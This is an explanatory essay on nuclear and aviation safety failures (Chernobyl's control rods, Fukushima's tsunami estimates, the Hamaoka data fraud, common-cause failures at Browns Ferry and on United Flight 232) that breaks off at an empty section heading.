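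Experts disagree about whether the rods alone were enough to start the surge. In 1990 NIKIET, the Moscow institute that had designed the reactor, calculated that they were not, and suggested additional causes such as failing pumps. The institute had an obvious interest in that answer. The commission rejected it because such calculations were too sensitive to the assumed starting conditions to rule out the rods as the sole cause. In another set of calculations, a 20 percent change in the assumed starting power distribution changed the number of fuel assemblies that reached destructive temperatures from 5 to 40. Plant records also gave no sign that the pumps had failed.

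### What the designers knew and the operators did not

On 30 November 1975 a fuel tube burst at Leningrad Unit 1 and the plant released radioactivity. The crew had been running the reactor with a margin well below 15 rods. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect, but a later government commission treated the reactor's physics as the problem. In May 1976 it stressed the need for a shutdown fast enough to counter the void effect. It also recorded the view of the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, that this required an additional emergency system, which Chernobyl still lacked in 1986.

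The designers raised the fuel enrichment, the proportion of easily split uranium, from 1.8 to 2 percent to make the reactor more stable, but the void coefficient still climbed to nearly +5β as the fuel burned up. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the authorities also responded to the Leningrad accident by adding limits on the reactivity margin to the operating rules. With a margin below 26 rods, the crew needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut down. The rules presented the margin as a way to keep the power evenly spread through the core, and nobody told the crews at other plants what had really happened at Leningrad.

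Engineers measured the rod effect in late 1983, during the start-up of the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and of Chernobyl Unit 4. NIKIET (1984) reported in a letter of 2 February that reactivity at Ignalina had risen as individual rods moved down from their highest position. For the manual rods, this happened over the first 1.5 metres of travel. The Kurchatov Institute had already warned that an emergency shutdown after a drop to half power could add reactivity, and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

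NIKIET told the RBMK plants that it planned to let crews fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and to keep the rest inserted at least half a metre into the core. The rule never reached the operating instructions, and might not have been enough, since the commission estimated that it would have allowed a margin of only 3 to 5 rods. The designers had already proposed better remedies. Their 1965 draft included absorbers as long as the core, and in 1977 they proposed driving a set of short rods up from below during an emergency shutdown. Most plants, including Chernobyl Unit 4, never adopted the 1977 proposal. The IAEA attributes the inaction to a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

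As a result, the crew knew that running below 15 rods broke a rule, but not that it could make the shutdown button dangerous. Boeing later left an automatic flight-control function out of the 737 MAX pilots' manuals.

### From INSAG-1 to INSAG-7

At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists blamed the accident on an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the operators. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the IAEA, found this account plausible and largely adopted it in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The Soviet account left out the flaw in the control rods, though it did acknowledge the danger of steam forming in the core, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported that August.

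Foreign analysts found the gap when they tried to reproduce the accident. Using the power distribution that Soviet scientists had supplied, some of them could not get so violent a surge from the void effect alone. They looked for another source of reactivity and proposed the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987. Shteynberg's commission then compared the crew's actions with the rules in force at the time and found that several of the alleged violations were not violations. INSAG revised its judgement in its 1992 report, INSAG-7.

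| Claim about the operators in INSAG-1 | Finding in INSAG-7 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which was forbidden | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling against the rules | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and that shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
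| They ran with too low a reactivity margin | True, and much more dangerous than INSAG had realised |

The commission also described how a similar accident could have happened even if nobody had broken a rule, which undermined the claim that the accident needed an improbable series of violations. A reactor running normally with a margin of 26 rods could automatically reduce its power after a fault. About an hour later, with the reactor at 200 to 300 megawatts, xenon could have brought the margin below 15 rods, and shutting the reactor down then could have led to a similar accident.

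INSAG still held the operators responsible for some decisions. They had withdrawn so many rods that an emergency shutdown would have been too slow even with well-designed ones. They had also changed the test on the spot, with the reactor in a very different state from the one they had planned for, and INSAG judged this the most reprehensible of their actions. That criticism is fair, because the crew did not need to know about a hidden flaw to stop a test that had gone off plan. The operators' decisions put the reactor in a bad state, but trying to shut it down was dangerous because of its design.

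Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, went to prison for his part in the accident. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995), he disputed parts of INSAG-7, including the claim that the high flow of water had caused boiling at the bottom of the core. He had a strong stake in the argument, but so did the Soviet institutes that had supplied the first account.

### Changes to the remaining RBMKs

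The Soviet authorities announced the main technical changes less than six weeks after the accident. The commission took this speed as evidence that the designers had long understood how to make the reactor safer. INSAG listed the changes in 1992, relying mostly on what Soviet officials had told it.

| Change | Effect on the flaw |
|---|---|
| Up to 90 fixed absorbers added to each core | Water accounts for less of the absorption, so losing it adds less reactivity |
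| Fuel enrichment raised from 2 to 2.4 percent | Makes up for the neutrons lost to the added absorbers |
| Normal margin raised to 43–48 rods, with shutdown required below 30 | More rods sit where they can cut the power at once, and the void coefficient is lower |
| Rods redesigned with longer absorbers and no water column at the bottom | Removes the cause of the initial rise in reactivity |
| Full insertion time cut from 18 to 12 seconds | The absorbers take effect sooner |
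| 24 additional fast rods | Remove more than 2β in under 2.5 seconds |
| Margin displayed in the control room | The crew can see when the margin is falling |
| Steady operation below 700 megawatts banned | Keeps the reactor out of its least stable range |

Until the new rods were ready, engineers reset the upper stops so that most rods always stayed 1.2 metres inside the core, which removed nearly all the water beneath the graphite. The authorities also introduced a two-key system to make it harder for crews to bypass the automatic protection.

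The improvement in the void coefficient depends on how operators use the richer fuel. INSAG warned that if they left the fuel in the reactor longer to get more energy from it, plutonium would build up and raise the coefficient again.

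## Fukushima Daiichi, 2011: a tsunami higher than the design allowed for

At 2:46 p.m. on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the Pacific coast of northern Japan. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant, the three running reactors shut down as intended, and diesel generators took over when the grid connection failed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 13 metres high swept over the site and knocked out almost all the emergency power. The operators could no longer remove the heat the fuel was still producing, and over the next few days all three cores melted. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

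The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres and had raised its estimate to 6.1 metres by 2009. In 2008, its engineers calculated that water could reach 15.7 metres on part of the site.

### How 3.1 metres became 6.1

The site was a coastal bluff about 30 metres high. TEPCO cut it down to 10 metres for Units 1 to 4 and 13 metres for Units 5 and 6. It put the seawater pumps, which carried the plant's heat to the ocean, on a shelf at 4 metres. (These heights are measured from a local reference level about 0.7 metres below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay.) In its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012), TEPCO explains that the firm rock lay well below the surface, and that it weighed the cost of digging and of pumping seawater uphill against the risk from waves.

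Ten metres looked generous in the 1960s, when Japanese engineers based the design tsunami on historical records and the highest level recorded nearby was 3.122 metres. A tide gauge at Onahama port, 50 km to the south, had recorded it in 1960 after a huge earthquake in Chile. TEPCO adopted that figure, and it was still the plant's official design basis in 2011.

In *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the IAEA criticises this use of the records. They covered only a few hundred years, and TEPCO added nothing to allow for rarer events. The records also contained no large earthquake along the part of the Japan Trench opposite Fukushima. At the trench, the Pacific plate slides beneath Japan. When the plates stick and then suddenly slip, the seabed moves and displaces the water above it. Farther north, such slips had sent water as high as 38 metres up the shore. According to one theory, the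 plates off Fukushima slipped too easily to build up enough strain for a tsunami that large.

Computer simulation of tsunamis became possible in the mid-1970s, and in February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for nuclear plants. The engineer models the seabed movement in each of several offshore zones, based on the largest earthquake known there, and checks that the model reproduces the historical tsunami. The engineer then varies the position, depth and angle of the fault and uses the version that produces the highest water level at the plant.

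TEPCO ran 145 simulations this way. The highest water level, 5.7 metres, came from a magnitude 8 version of an earthquake that had struck off Fukushima in 1938. The company raised the pump motors by 20 centimetres and sealed openings in the buildings. In 2009 it repeated the calculation with newer seabed maps and tide data, got 6.1 metres, and modified the pumps again.

TEPCO considered the method conservative because varying the fault gave waves about twice as high, on average, as the largest in the historical record. But the variations only allowed for error in earthquakes the model already included. The society's model had no source in the trench opposite Fukushima, so none of the 145 simulations included a large earthquake there.

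### The 2008 calculations

In July 2002, five months after the engineers' society published its method, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion issued an assessment that contradicted it. The headquarters stated that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima, where no such earthquake was on record. It estimated the chance for any particular stretch at about 6 percent in 30 years, or roughly one such earthquake every 500 years. But the government's disaster-planning council left this earthquake out of its 2006 report because it planned only for earthquakes that had already happened.

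In 2008, while rechecking its plants against new seismic guidelines, TEPCO considered whether to include the earthquake that the headquarters had described. One outside expert advised including it, and another called the question difficult. The headquarters had not specified how the seabed would move, so TEPCO's engineers took the model of a magnitude 8.3 earthquake that occurred farther north in 1896 and moved it opposite the plant. In their calculation, the water reached 8.4 to 10.2 metres at the intakes and 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, well above the ground on which Units 1 to 4 stood.

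The engineers presented this to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, and Masao Yoshida, a senior manager who would be running the plant when the tsunami came. At a second meeting, on 31 July 2008, they described an offshore breakwater that would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. It would lower the water at the pumps by only a metre or two, and it might reflect waves towards neighbouring towns. A longer breakwater and a wall beside the buildings could together protect the main site.

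Muto and Yoshida decided to keep using the existing method and to ask the engineers' society to study the missing source. The formal request went out in June 2009. TEPCO's reasons were that no large earthquake had ever struck there, that the society's method was the accepted standard, and that the disaster-planning council had also left the source out. Several employees involved thought the 15.7-metre figure was unrealistic.

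TEPCO also had evidence from an actual tsunami, the Jogan tsunami of 869, which flooded the plain around Sendai, north of the plant, and left sand far inland. In October 2008 the seismologist Kenji Satake gave TEPCO a draft paper that used these deposits to estimate the earthquake's location and size. Using his models, TEPCO calculated that the water would reach 8.7 to 9.2 metres at the Daiichi intakes, enough to submerge the pumps but not to reach the buildings. The company then looked for deposits along the Fukushima coast, found them at heights of up to about 4 metres in the north and found none in the south, and concluded that the source needed more research. The absence of sand in the south was weak evidence because, as one Japanese seismologist told the Wall Street Journal after the accident, the plant's own site had been a high cliff.

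| Year | Assumed earthquake | Highest water level | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Chile, 1960 | 3.1 m | Put the pumps at 4 m and the lowest reactor buildings at 10 m |
| 2002 | Magnitude 8 off Fukushima, based on 1938 | 5.7 m | Raised pump motors, sealed openings |
| 2008 | Magnitude 8.3 in the trench off Fukushima | 10.2 m at the intakes, 15.7 m on site | Asked for a study |
| 2008 | Jogan, 869 | 9.2 m at the intakes | Searched for deposits, asked for a study |
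| 2009 | Same as 2002, with newer data | 6.1 m | Modified the pumps |
| 2011 | Magnitude 9.0 (actual event) | 13.1 m at the shore, 15.5 m on site | |

A separate calculation may have made the danger look remote. In 2006 TEPCO had tested a new probabilistic method on the plant, which estimated that a tsunami above 10 metres would occur once in 100,000 to a million years. The company says it did not treat this as a real frequency. But if the earthquake described by the headquarters came every 500 years and flooded the buildings each time, such floods would be at least 200 times as frequent as the method estimated. The ratio might have been lower, since the earthquake would not always strike in the worst place, but such a large gap showed how much the estimate depended on which earthquake sources the analysts considered credible.

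The regulator did little to force a decision. TEPCO says it reported the 5.7-metre estimate to the government in 2002 and that the government approved it, but the IAEA found that the company never formally submitted it and that the regulator never reviewed it. According to Japanese accounts, the regulator had no power to change an existing plant's design basis. In June 2009 a member of a government review panel asked why TEPCO's interim report on earthquakes left out the Jogan event. Officials replied that tsunamis belonged in the final report, which was not due for years. TEPCO showed the regulator both of its 2008 calculations on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

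### Above ten metres

The earthquake also exceeded the plant's design basis, but the shaking did far less harm than the flood. At Unit 2 the east–west shaking was about a quarter stronger than the value TEPCO had adopted in 2008. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament suspected that the shaking had broken pipes or generators at Unit 1 before the water arrived. The IAEA rejected this, partly because, according to the records, the generators had failed immediately after their seawater pumps. Japanese designers had built large margins into the structures, which absorbed the extra shaking. Flood damage, by contrast, increased abruptly once the water rose above the level of the ground around the buildings.

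| Water level at Units 1–4 | What floods | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 m | Nothing essential | All emergency systems |
| 4 to 10 m | Seawater pumps, which also cool most of the diesel generators | Switchgear, batteries and air-cooled generators |
| Well above 10 m | Basement generators, switchgear and most batteries | Very little |

At Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's plant 12 km south of Daiichi, the tsunami was about 9 metres high and the buildings stood at an elevation of 12 metres. Water ran up onto part of the site and the plant lost 9 of its 12 diesel generators, but one outside power line survived and the crews shut down all four reactors safely.

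At Daiichi the ground sank by about 0.66 metres during the earthquake, and the tsunami rose several metres above it. Water poured into the turbine buildings, where TEPCO had put most of the generators and the switchgear, the equipment that routes electricity to pumps and valves. The result was a common-cause failure that made 12 of the plant's 13 diesel generators useless within minutes. The flood did not destroy two of the 12, which were air-cooled and stood above basement level at Units 2 and 4, but their switchgear was in a basement, so they could not deliver power.

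The exception was an air-cooled generator at Unit 6. It stood at ground level on the higher part of the site and did not need the seawater pumps, and its switchgear stayed dry. Workers ran cables from it to Unit 5, and neither reactor melted down. Both had been shut down for maintenance before the earthquake, which made them easier to cool.

Batteries were supposed to keep instruments and some cooling systems running until generators or the grid returned. The flood disabled the batteries at Units 1 and 2, and operators collected car batteries to power their gauges. Damage to the core of Unit 1 began 4 to 7 hours after the power failed. Unit 3 had battery power for more than a day, and a steam-driven pump at Unit 2 kept running without electrical control for almost three days, but those cores melted too.

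### Why Onagawa survived

The Onagawa plant, about 120 km north of Daiichi, was closer to the epicentre and was hit by a tsunami of about the same height. Its owner, the Tohoku Electric Power Company, had started from nearly the same estimate, about 3 metres, based on interviews with local people and on the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933. A company committee also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611. The committee did not know how high either of these had been at the site, but it set the ground level at 14.8 metres.

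Tohoku kept revising its estimate of the tsunami height. In 1987 it searched for traces of the Jogan tsunami on the Sendai plain and simulated the 1611 tsunami, which gave 9.1 metres. In 2002 the method of the engineers' society gave 13.6 metres, still below the plant's ground level. The 2011 earthquake cut four of the plant's five outside power lines. Seawater came in through a pump conduit and disabled two of the plant's eight generators, but the rest were enough and the reactors cooled down safely.

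Synolakis and Kânoğlu's *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (2015) credits Tohoku with a better safety culture, and Tohoku's decisions do look better than TEPCO's. But its engineers also had stronger local reasons for caution. Onagawa lies among V-shaped inlets that amplify tsunamis, on a coast with a long history of them, while Fukushima's coast is straight and its recorded tsunamis were low. Onagawa's margin was also thin, because the ground there sank by a metre, which left the site less than a metre above the water.

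### Whether TEPCO could have prevented the accident

TEPCO made one error in the 1960s, when it chose a design tsunami height of 3.1 metres, and another when it failed to protect the plant against much higher water by 2011. People who disagree about Fukushima often have different errors in mind.

The sociologist John Downer argues that the original belief reflected the seismology of its time. Plate tectonics was a new theory in 1966, nobody could yet simulate a tsunami from its source, and other Japanese utilities relied on the same kind of records. In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), he is also wary of accounts that blame the accident on avoidable lapses, because they protect the credibility of the people who calculate nuclear risks.

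The Russian researchers Soloviev and Go, however, listed the Jogan earthquake in a 1974 catalogue at about magnitude 8.6 and cited 19 studies of it published between 1868 and 1969. Synolakis and Kânoğlu take this as proof that the information existed. It at least shows that a wider search in the 1960s would have found evidence of a very large tsunami in the region, but not of how high the water would have been at Fukushima.

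Their case is stronger for the later years. In 1975 the Japanese seismologist Masataka Ando argued that successive earthquakes on a plate boundary differ in size, so the last large one may not be the largest possible. Engineers elsewhere responded by assuming that the worst known earthquake could strike anywhere along a given coast. Synolakis and Kânoğlu also criticise a study that TEPCO presented in November 2010. The company added a 1.3-metre tide to a 4.4-metre tsunami, got 5.7 metres again, and declared its plants safe, apparently without ever calculating how far the water would run up on land.

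One of their criticisms may be overstated. They say TEPCO's design earthquake was magnitude 7.5 and should have been at least 8.2, but the IAEA gives the 2002 figure as magnitude 8. If the IAEA is right, the missing location mattered much more than the magnitude.

TEPCO's main defence, which is largely true, is that nobody expected a magnitude 9.0 rupture across several zones that seismologists had treated separately. The headquarters did not foresee it either, even in a forecast it published two months before. But TEPCO did not need to predict the earthquake to protect the plant from the water. Its 2008 calculation had put the flood within about 20 centimetres of the level the water reached, although the match was that close partly by luck.

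It is harder to say whether protection could have been ready in time. A breakwater begun in July 2008 would still have been under construction in March 2011. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court rejected damages claims against the government, partly because it found that a sea wall designed from the 2008 calculation would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a wider range of directions. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that watertight buildings could have prevented the accident. In March 2025 the court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former executive.

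Synolakis and Kânoğlu point to a much cheaper measure, which was to place the generators 6 metres higher. They believe the generators would probably have survived there, and that the change would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The US National Research Council was less confident that moving equipment would have been enough. The generators at Units 2 and 4 partly support that caution, because they survived but could not power anything. TEPCO would also have had to protect some switchgear and batteries, but all this work would still have been far quicker than building a breakwater.

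The original figure is fairly easy to excuse, but TEPCO's inaction after 2008 is not. TEPCO treated the earthquake missing from its design assumptions as a scientific question that experts had to settle before it spent money. It could have sealed some doors and moved some equipment uphill while the question remained open. In October 2012 a reform group inside TEPCO conceded that the company could have prepared better and had feared that new safety measures would alarm the public and strengthen the case for shutting plants down.

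### Stress tests and FLEX

Two weeks after the accident, European leaders called for "stress tests" of the EU's nuclear plants, and Switzerland and Ukraine also took part. Operators first checked each plant against its design basis. Then they assumed progressively worse earthquakes and floods until something essential would fail, which showed how much margin the plant had and where its cliff edges were. They also assumed that the plant had lost all power or its access to cooling water, whatever the cause or likelihood. National regulators reviewed the results, and teams from other countries then checked the regulators' work.

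The European Commission reported in October 2012 that almost every plant needed improvements, which it expected to cost between €10 billion and €25 billion in total. At four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing power or cooling. The tests were not legally binding, and each country decided what to require. The EU has not made the tests regular. Its lasting legal change was a 2014 directive that requires member states to review one safety topic together at least every six years. They reviewed the ageing of plants in 2017 and fire protection in 2023.

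American utilities developed a strategy called FLEX, and in March 2012 the NRC ordered all plants to adopt measures of this kind. Planners assume that a plant has lost all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water, whatever the reason. Operators first rely on installed equipment, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. They then connect portable pumps and generators stored at the site to fittings the utility has already installed. Two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, can deliver more equipment within about 24 hours.

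This approach avoids much of the argument that delayed TEPCO, because utilities can buy a pump without first agreeing on which earthquake is credible. But the pump also has to survive the disaster, so the NRC's staff had proposed that utilities protect the equipment against new, often higher, estimates of floods and earthquakes. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to drop that requirement from the permanent rule, which took effect that September. The rule requires reasonable protection against natural hazards as severe as those in the plant's existing design basis. The NRC left anything more severe to case-by-case review, and many utilities had already taken the new estimates into account. Still, at a plant that meets only the minimum, FLEX depends on the same flood estimate as the equipment it is supposed to replace.

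The rule may not last in its present form. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, with final rules due by November 2026.

### The Hamaoka earthquake data

In 2012, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), whose stricter standards required utilities to reassess earthquake and tsunami hazards before restarting a reactor. Chubu Electric Power Company applied to restart its Hamaoka plant, which stands southwest of Tokyo in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. According to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026), the NRA broadly approved the plant's design earthquake in September 2023 and its design tsunami in October 2024.

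On 5 January 2026 Chubu disclosed that its staff might have chosen earthquake data to make the shaking look weaker, and a committee of outside lawyers has since confirmed that they did. Chubu had told the NRA that it calculated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and used the one closest to their average. But the staff had first picked the set they wanted and then selected 19 others to make it look average, as Xinhua reported in *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

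To see why this was hard to catch, suppose a fair set of 20 waves would have an average strength of 100, but the staff want to use one with a strength of 85. They can keep calculating waves and discard the stronger ones until they have 19 others scattered around 85. The wave they wanted is then the closest to the average of the 20 they hand over, so a reviewer who checks only those 20 will find that the claim is true.

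The committee found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 assessments it had doubts about. The practices began by about 2012, as World Nuclear News reported in *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Staff felt pressured by senior managers over delays to the restart. Senior managers dismissed concerns that employees raised in 2019 and 2021.

The NRA's technical review uncovered none of this. A whistleblower contacted the agency in February 2025, and Chubu admitted the misconduct that December, according to The Japan News' *Japan's Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026). TEPCO's engineers had calculated an alarming number and shown it to their managers, who put off acting on it. At Hamaoka, staff left the unwelcome results out of the application, so the regulator could not question them.

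The Hamaoka reactors have been shut down since 2011, so none operated on the basis of the false data. In September 2026 Chubu announced that it would withdraw its restart applications and that its president and chairman would resign. On 26 November the company gave the government a reform plan and announced disciplinary action against seven former executives, according to Jiji Press in *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

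## Browns Ferry, 1975, and United 232, 1989: backups lost to a single event

Two backup pumps that each fail to start once in 1,000 demands will both fail once in a million demands if their failures are independent. But if 5 percent of the failures come from causes that disable both pumps at once, as the flood at Fukushima did to the diesel generators, both pumps will fail about once in 20,000 demands, or roughly 50 times as often. The designers of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant and the DC-10 airliner provided several backups, but a candle flame at Browns Ferry and a burst engine on United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, each disabled systems that were supposed to fail independently.

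### The beta-factor model

Karl Fleming, an engineer at the American reactor company General Atomic, proposed this way of counting shared failures in 1975. In his *beta-factor model*, beta is the share of a component's failures in which its duplicates fail too. (It is unrelated to the β that physicists use for delayed neutrons.) For the two pumps, shared causes contribute 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005, to the probability that both fail. Independent failures add only 0.00095 squared, or about 0.0000009.

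| Pumps installed | All fail, if independent | All fail, if beta is 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 1,000 demands | Once in 1,000 demands |
| 2 | Once in 1 million | Once in 19,600 |
| 3 | Once in 1 billion | Once in 20,000 |

When the calculation includes shared causes, adding a third pump barely reduces the risk, while halving beta nearly halves it. The model slightly understates the third pump's benefit because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every pump. Later versions allow for causes that disable only two of the three pumps.

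Analysts estimate beta from failure records. If the records list 200 pump failures and 10 of them had a shared cause, beta is 5 percent. A single plant has too few failures for this, so analysts pool records from many plants and judge whether each event could have happened at the plant they are studying. Most estimates fall between 1 and 10 percent, and analysts with little data often start from 10 percent. Engineers using IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, can instead score a design on a checklist that includes physical separation and differences between the duplicates. The score gives a beta between 0.5 and 10 percent.

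Both methods work best for common, minor causes, such as the wrong grease in every pump. A rare event that would destroy all the pumps probably doesn't appear in the records, so somebody has to think of it and add it separately. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives two examples from aviation. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In the other case, the same maintenance staff refitted the oil lines of all three engines on a Lockheed L-1011 without the seals that prevent leaks.

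### The fire at Browns Ferry

In March 1975, the Tennessee Valley Authority was running two reactors at Browns Ferry, Alabama. They shared a control room, which sat above a "cable spreading room". From there, cables ran through holes in the walls to equipment throughout the plant. Ventilation kept the air pressure in the spreading room slightly higher than in the reactor building next door.

Workers had opened the seal around one of these holes to add more cables. On 22 March, as the NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975) describes, they were checking a temporary seal for leaks by watching whether the air moved a candle flame. They found a strong draught and stuffed polyurethane foam into the gap, and the candle set the foam alight. The design called for a fire-retardant coating over the foam in the finished seal, but according to Nuclear Engineering International the coating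 was not in place. The draught carried the fire to the other side of the wall, where it spread along the cables while workers were still fighting it on their own side.

*Safety Deficiencies at Browns Ferry Nuclear*, by the anti-nuclear group NIRS, reports that the fire burned for seven and a half hours and destroyed more than 1,600 cables. Plant managers were reluctant to spray water on live electrical equipment, but once they agreed that evening, firefighters soon put the fire out. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) reports that the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's.

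The pumps were mostly undamaged, but they had lost their power or control cables. The designers had put cables for duplicate systems in separate trays, but in places they had run conduits for one system close to trays for another. They had also exempted the wiring of some indicator lights from the separation rules because they didn't consider it important to safety. Short circuits in that wiring helped cut off power to safety equipment.

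Operators shut down Unit 1 about half an hour after the fire started, but the fuel was still boiling water away. The only pump that could still force water in at full reactor pressure was a small one that served the control rods, and it couldn't keep up. The operators opened relief valves to lower the pressure until the condensate booster pumps could push water in. These were ordinary equipment for generating electricity, and nobody had counted on them in an emergency. The water level fell from about 5 metres above the fuel to about 1.2 metres before it recovered. That evening the operators lost control of the relief valves for several hours, and the pressure rose too high for the booster pumps. By then the fuel was producing less heat, and the small pump was enough. Neither core was damaged.

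### Separation and fire rules

The NRC had been operating for less than three months when the fire broke out. It first told plants to check their cable seals, the flammable materials in the seals and their procedures for using flames nearby. A special review group then published wider proposals in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (1976), by Collins, Levine and colleagues. Before the damaged units restarted, the Tennessee Valley Authority rerouted circuits, coated cables with fire retardant and installed fixed water sprays.

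In 1980 the NRC turned the main lessons into detailed rules, known as Appendix R. Where a single fire could reach the cables or equipment of duplicate shutdown systems, plants had to protect at least one of the systems in one of three ways:

- a barrier between them that resists fire for three hours;
- a barrier that resists fire for one hour, together with fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or similar equipment;
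- a horizontal gap of at least 20 feet (6 metres) with nothing combustible in it, together with detectors and automatic suppression.

In places where none of these was practical, such as a cable spreading room, the plant needed another means of shutting down that did not depend on that room. This was a better remedy than adding pumps because it addressed the shared cause. The barriers also had to withstand fire for their rated time, and in 1992 the NRC warned plants that Thermo-Lag, a material many of them had wrapped around cables, had failed sooner than that in fire tests. Since 2004 the NRC has let plants use a risk assessment to justify different arrangements.

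### How the DC-10 lost all its hydraulics

On 19 July 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 was flying from Denver to Chicago with 296 people on board. At 3:16 p.m. the fan disk in its tail engine burst. Fragments of the disk, a heavy titanium wheel that held the fan blades, tore through the tail.

The DC-10 was too large for pilots to move its control surfaces by hand, so it used hydraulic fluid under pressure. It had three separate hydraulic systems, any one of which was enough to keep flying and land. A different engine drove the pumps for each system. If an engine stopped, motors could transfer power from another system without mixing the fluids. If all three engines stopped, a small generator in the airstream could run an extra pump.

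These arrangements protected the aircraft against losing its pumps, but none of them could replace lost fluid. The bursting engine tore away parts of system 2, and its fragments cut the pipes of systems 1 and 3 in the right side of the horizontal tail. The crew deployed the emergency generator, but there was no fluid left to pump.

To protect against engine debris, McDonnell Douglas ran the three sets of pipes along different routes and ended system 3's pipes short of the area it considered most exposed, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990). But all three had to reach the tail, where there was little room, so they still ran close together near the engine.

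### Why the certification argument failed

Regulators required an engine's casing to contain a single broken blade. A broken disk carries far too much energy for a practical casing to stop, so manufacturers had to make disks that would not break during their service life. Tests indicated that a defect-free disk of this type could make 54,000 flights without cracking, and the FAA approved the type for 18,000. The disk on Flight 232 burst after 15,503 flights, because a crack had grown from a brittle flaw present since the disk was made in 1971. The disk had passed six inspections. At the last one, 760 flights before the accident, the crack was about 1.3 centimetres long, and the NTSB concluded that a proper inspection would probably have found it.

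In January 1970 the FAA imposed a special condition on the DC-10, requiring design features to minimise hazardous damage if a disk burst. McDonnell Douglas replied in July that the chance of one engine's failure harming other systems was "extremely remote", and the FAA accepted this within three weeks. At the time there was no official guidance on how large the fragments would be or how widely they would spread. The FAA wrote guidance for its own offices in 1975 but published none for manufacturers until 1988.

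The industry considered the loss of all three hydraulic systems too unlikely to need a procedure. Downer quotes its argument that any knowledgeable person "would unequivocally conclude that the failure mode would not occur". That conclusion was reasonable for three unrelated leaks, but not for a single burst beside all three sets of pipes.

There had been warnings by 1989. The NTSB found that between 1976 and 1983, 52 engine disks had broken without being contained by the engine casing, and 15 of those failures caused significant or severe damage to the aircraft. In 1981 a fan assembly broke out of the tail engine of an L-1011 over New Jersey and disabled three of its four hydraulic systems. The crew landed using the fourth. In 1985 a badly repaired bulkhead gave way on a Japan Airlines 747, and the damage drained all four systems. The crew tried to steer with the engines, but the aircraft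 hit a mountain and 520 people died.

Downer uses a deliberately extreme example to show how a backup can introduce a new danger. Suppose an engine has a one in ten chance of failing on a flight, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and the aircraft can fly on a single engine. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8 percent. With four, it rises to about 3.9 percent, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the added protection against losing every engine. Real engines are far more reliable, but the same effect can make an extra engine less useful than it seems.

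### Steering with the engines

The DC-10 rolled to the right as it lost its controls. Captain Al Haynes reduced power on the left engine, and the wings levelled. Dennis Fitch, an off-duty United instructor among the passengers, came forward and worked the throttles of the two wing engines with both hands.

More thrust on one side swings the nose towards the other side, which makes the aircraft bank and turn. Controlling height is harder. An aircraft with fixed control surfaces settles towards the speed at which lift balances its weight. If it flies slower, it sinks and picks up speed, then overshoots, climbs and slows down again. Each cycle of this motion, called a phugoid, takes about a minute on a large jet. The crew could damp it with small, well-timed changes of thrust, but had to make each change 20 to 40 seconds before they needed its effect.

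They reached Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the burst. Without hydraulics they could not extend the wing flaps that let an airliner fly slowly, so they came in at about 215 knots (400 km/h), descending at 8 metres a second. The right wing dropped just before touchdown, and the aircraft broke up and caught fire. The crash killed 112 people, and 184 survived. The official death count is 111 because the NTSB counted only deaths within 30 days, and one passenger died after 31.

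Other DC-10 pilots then tried the same flight in a simulator. They could control speed, direction, descent or touchdown point separately, but almost never all at once. The NTSB concluded that a safe runway landing was not possible and that training would not have helped. It praised the crew for far exceeding reasonable expectations.

### Changes to the hydraulics

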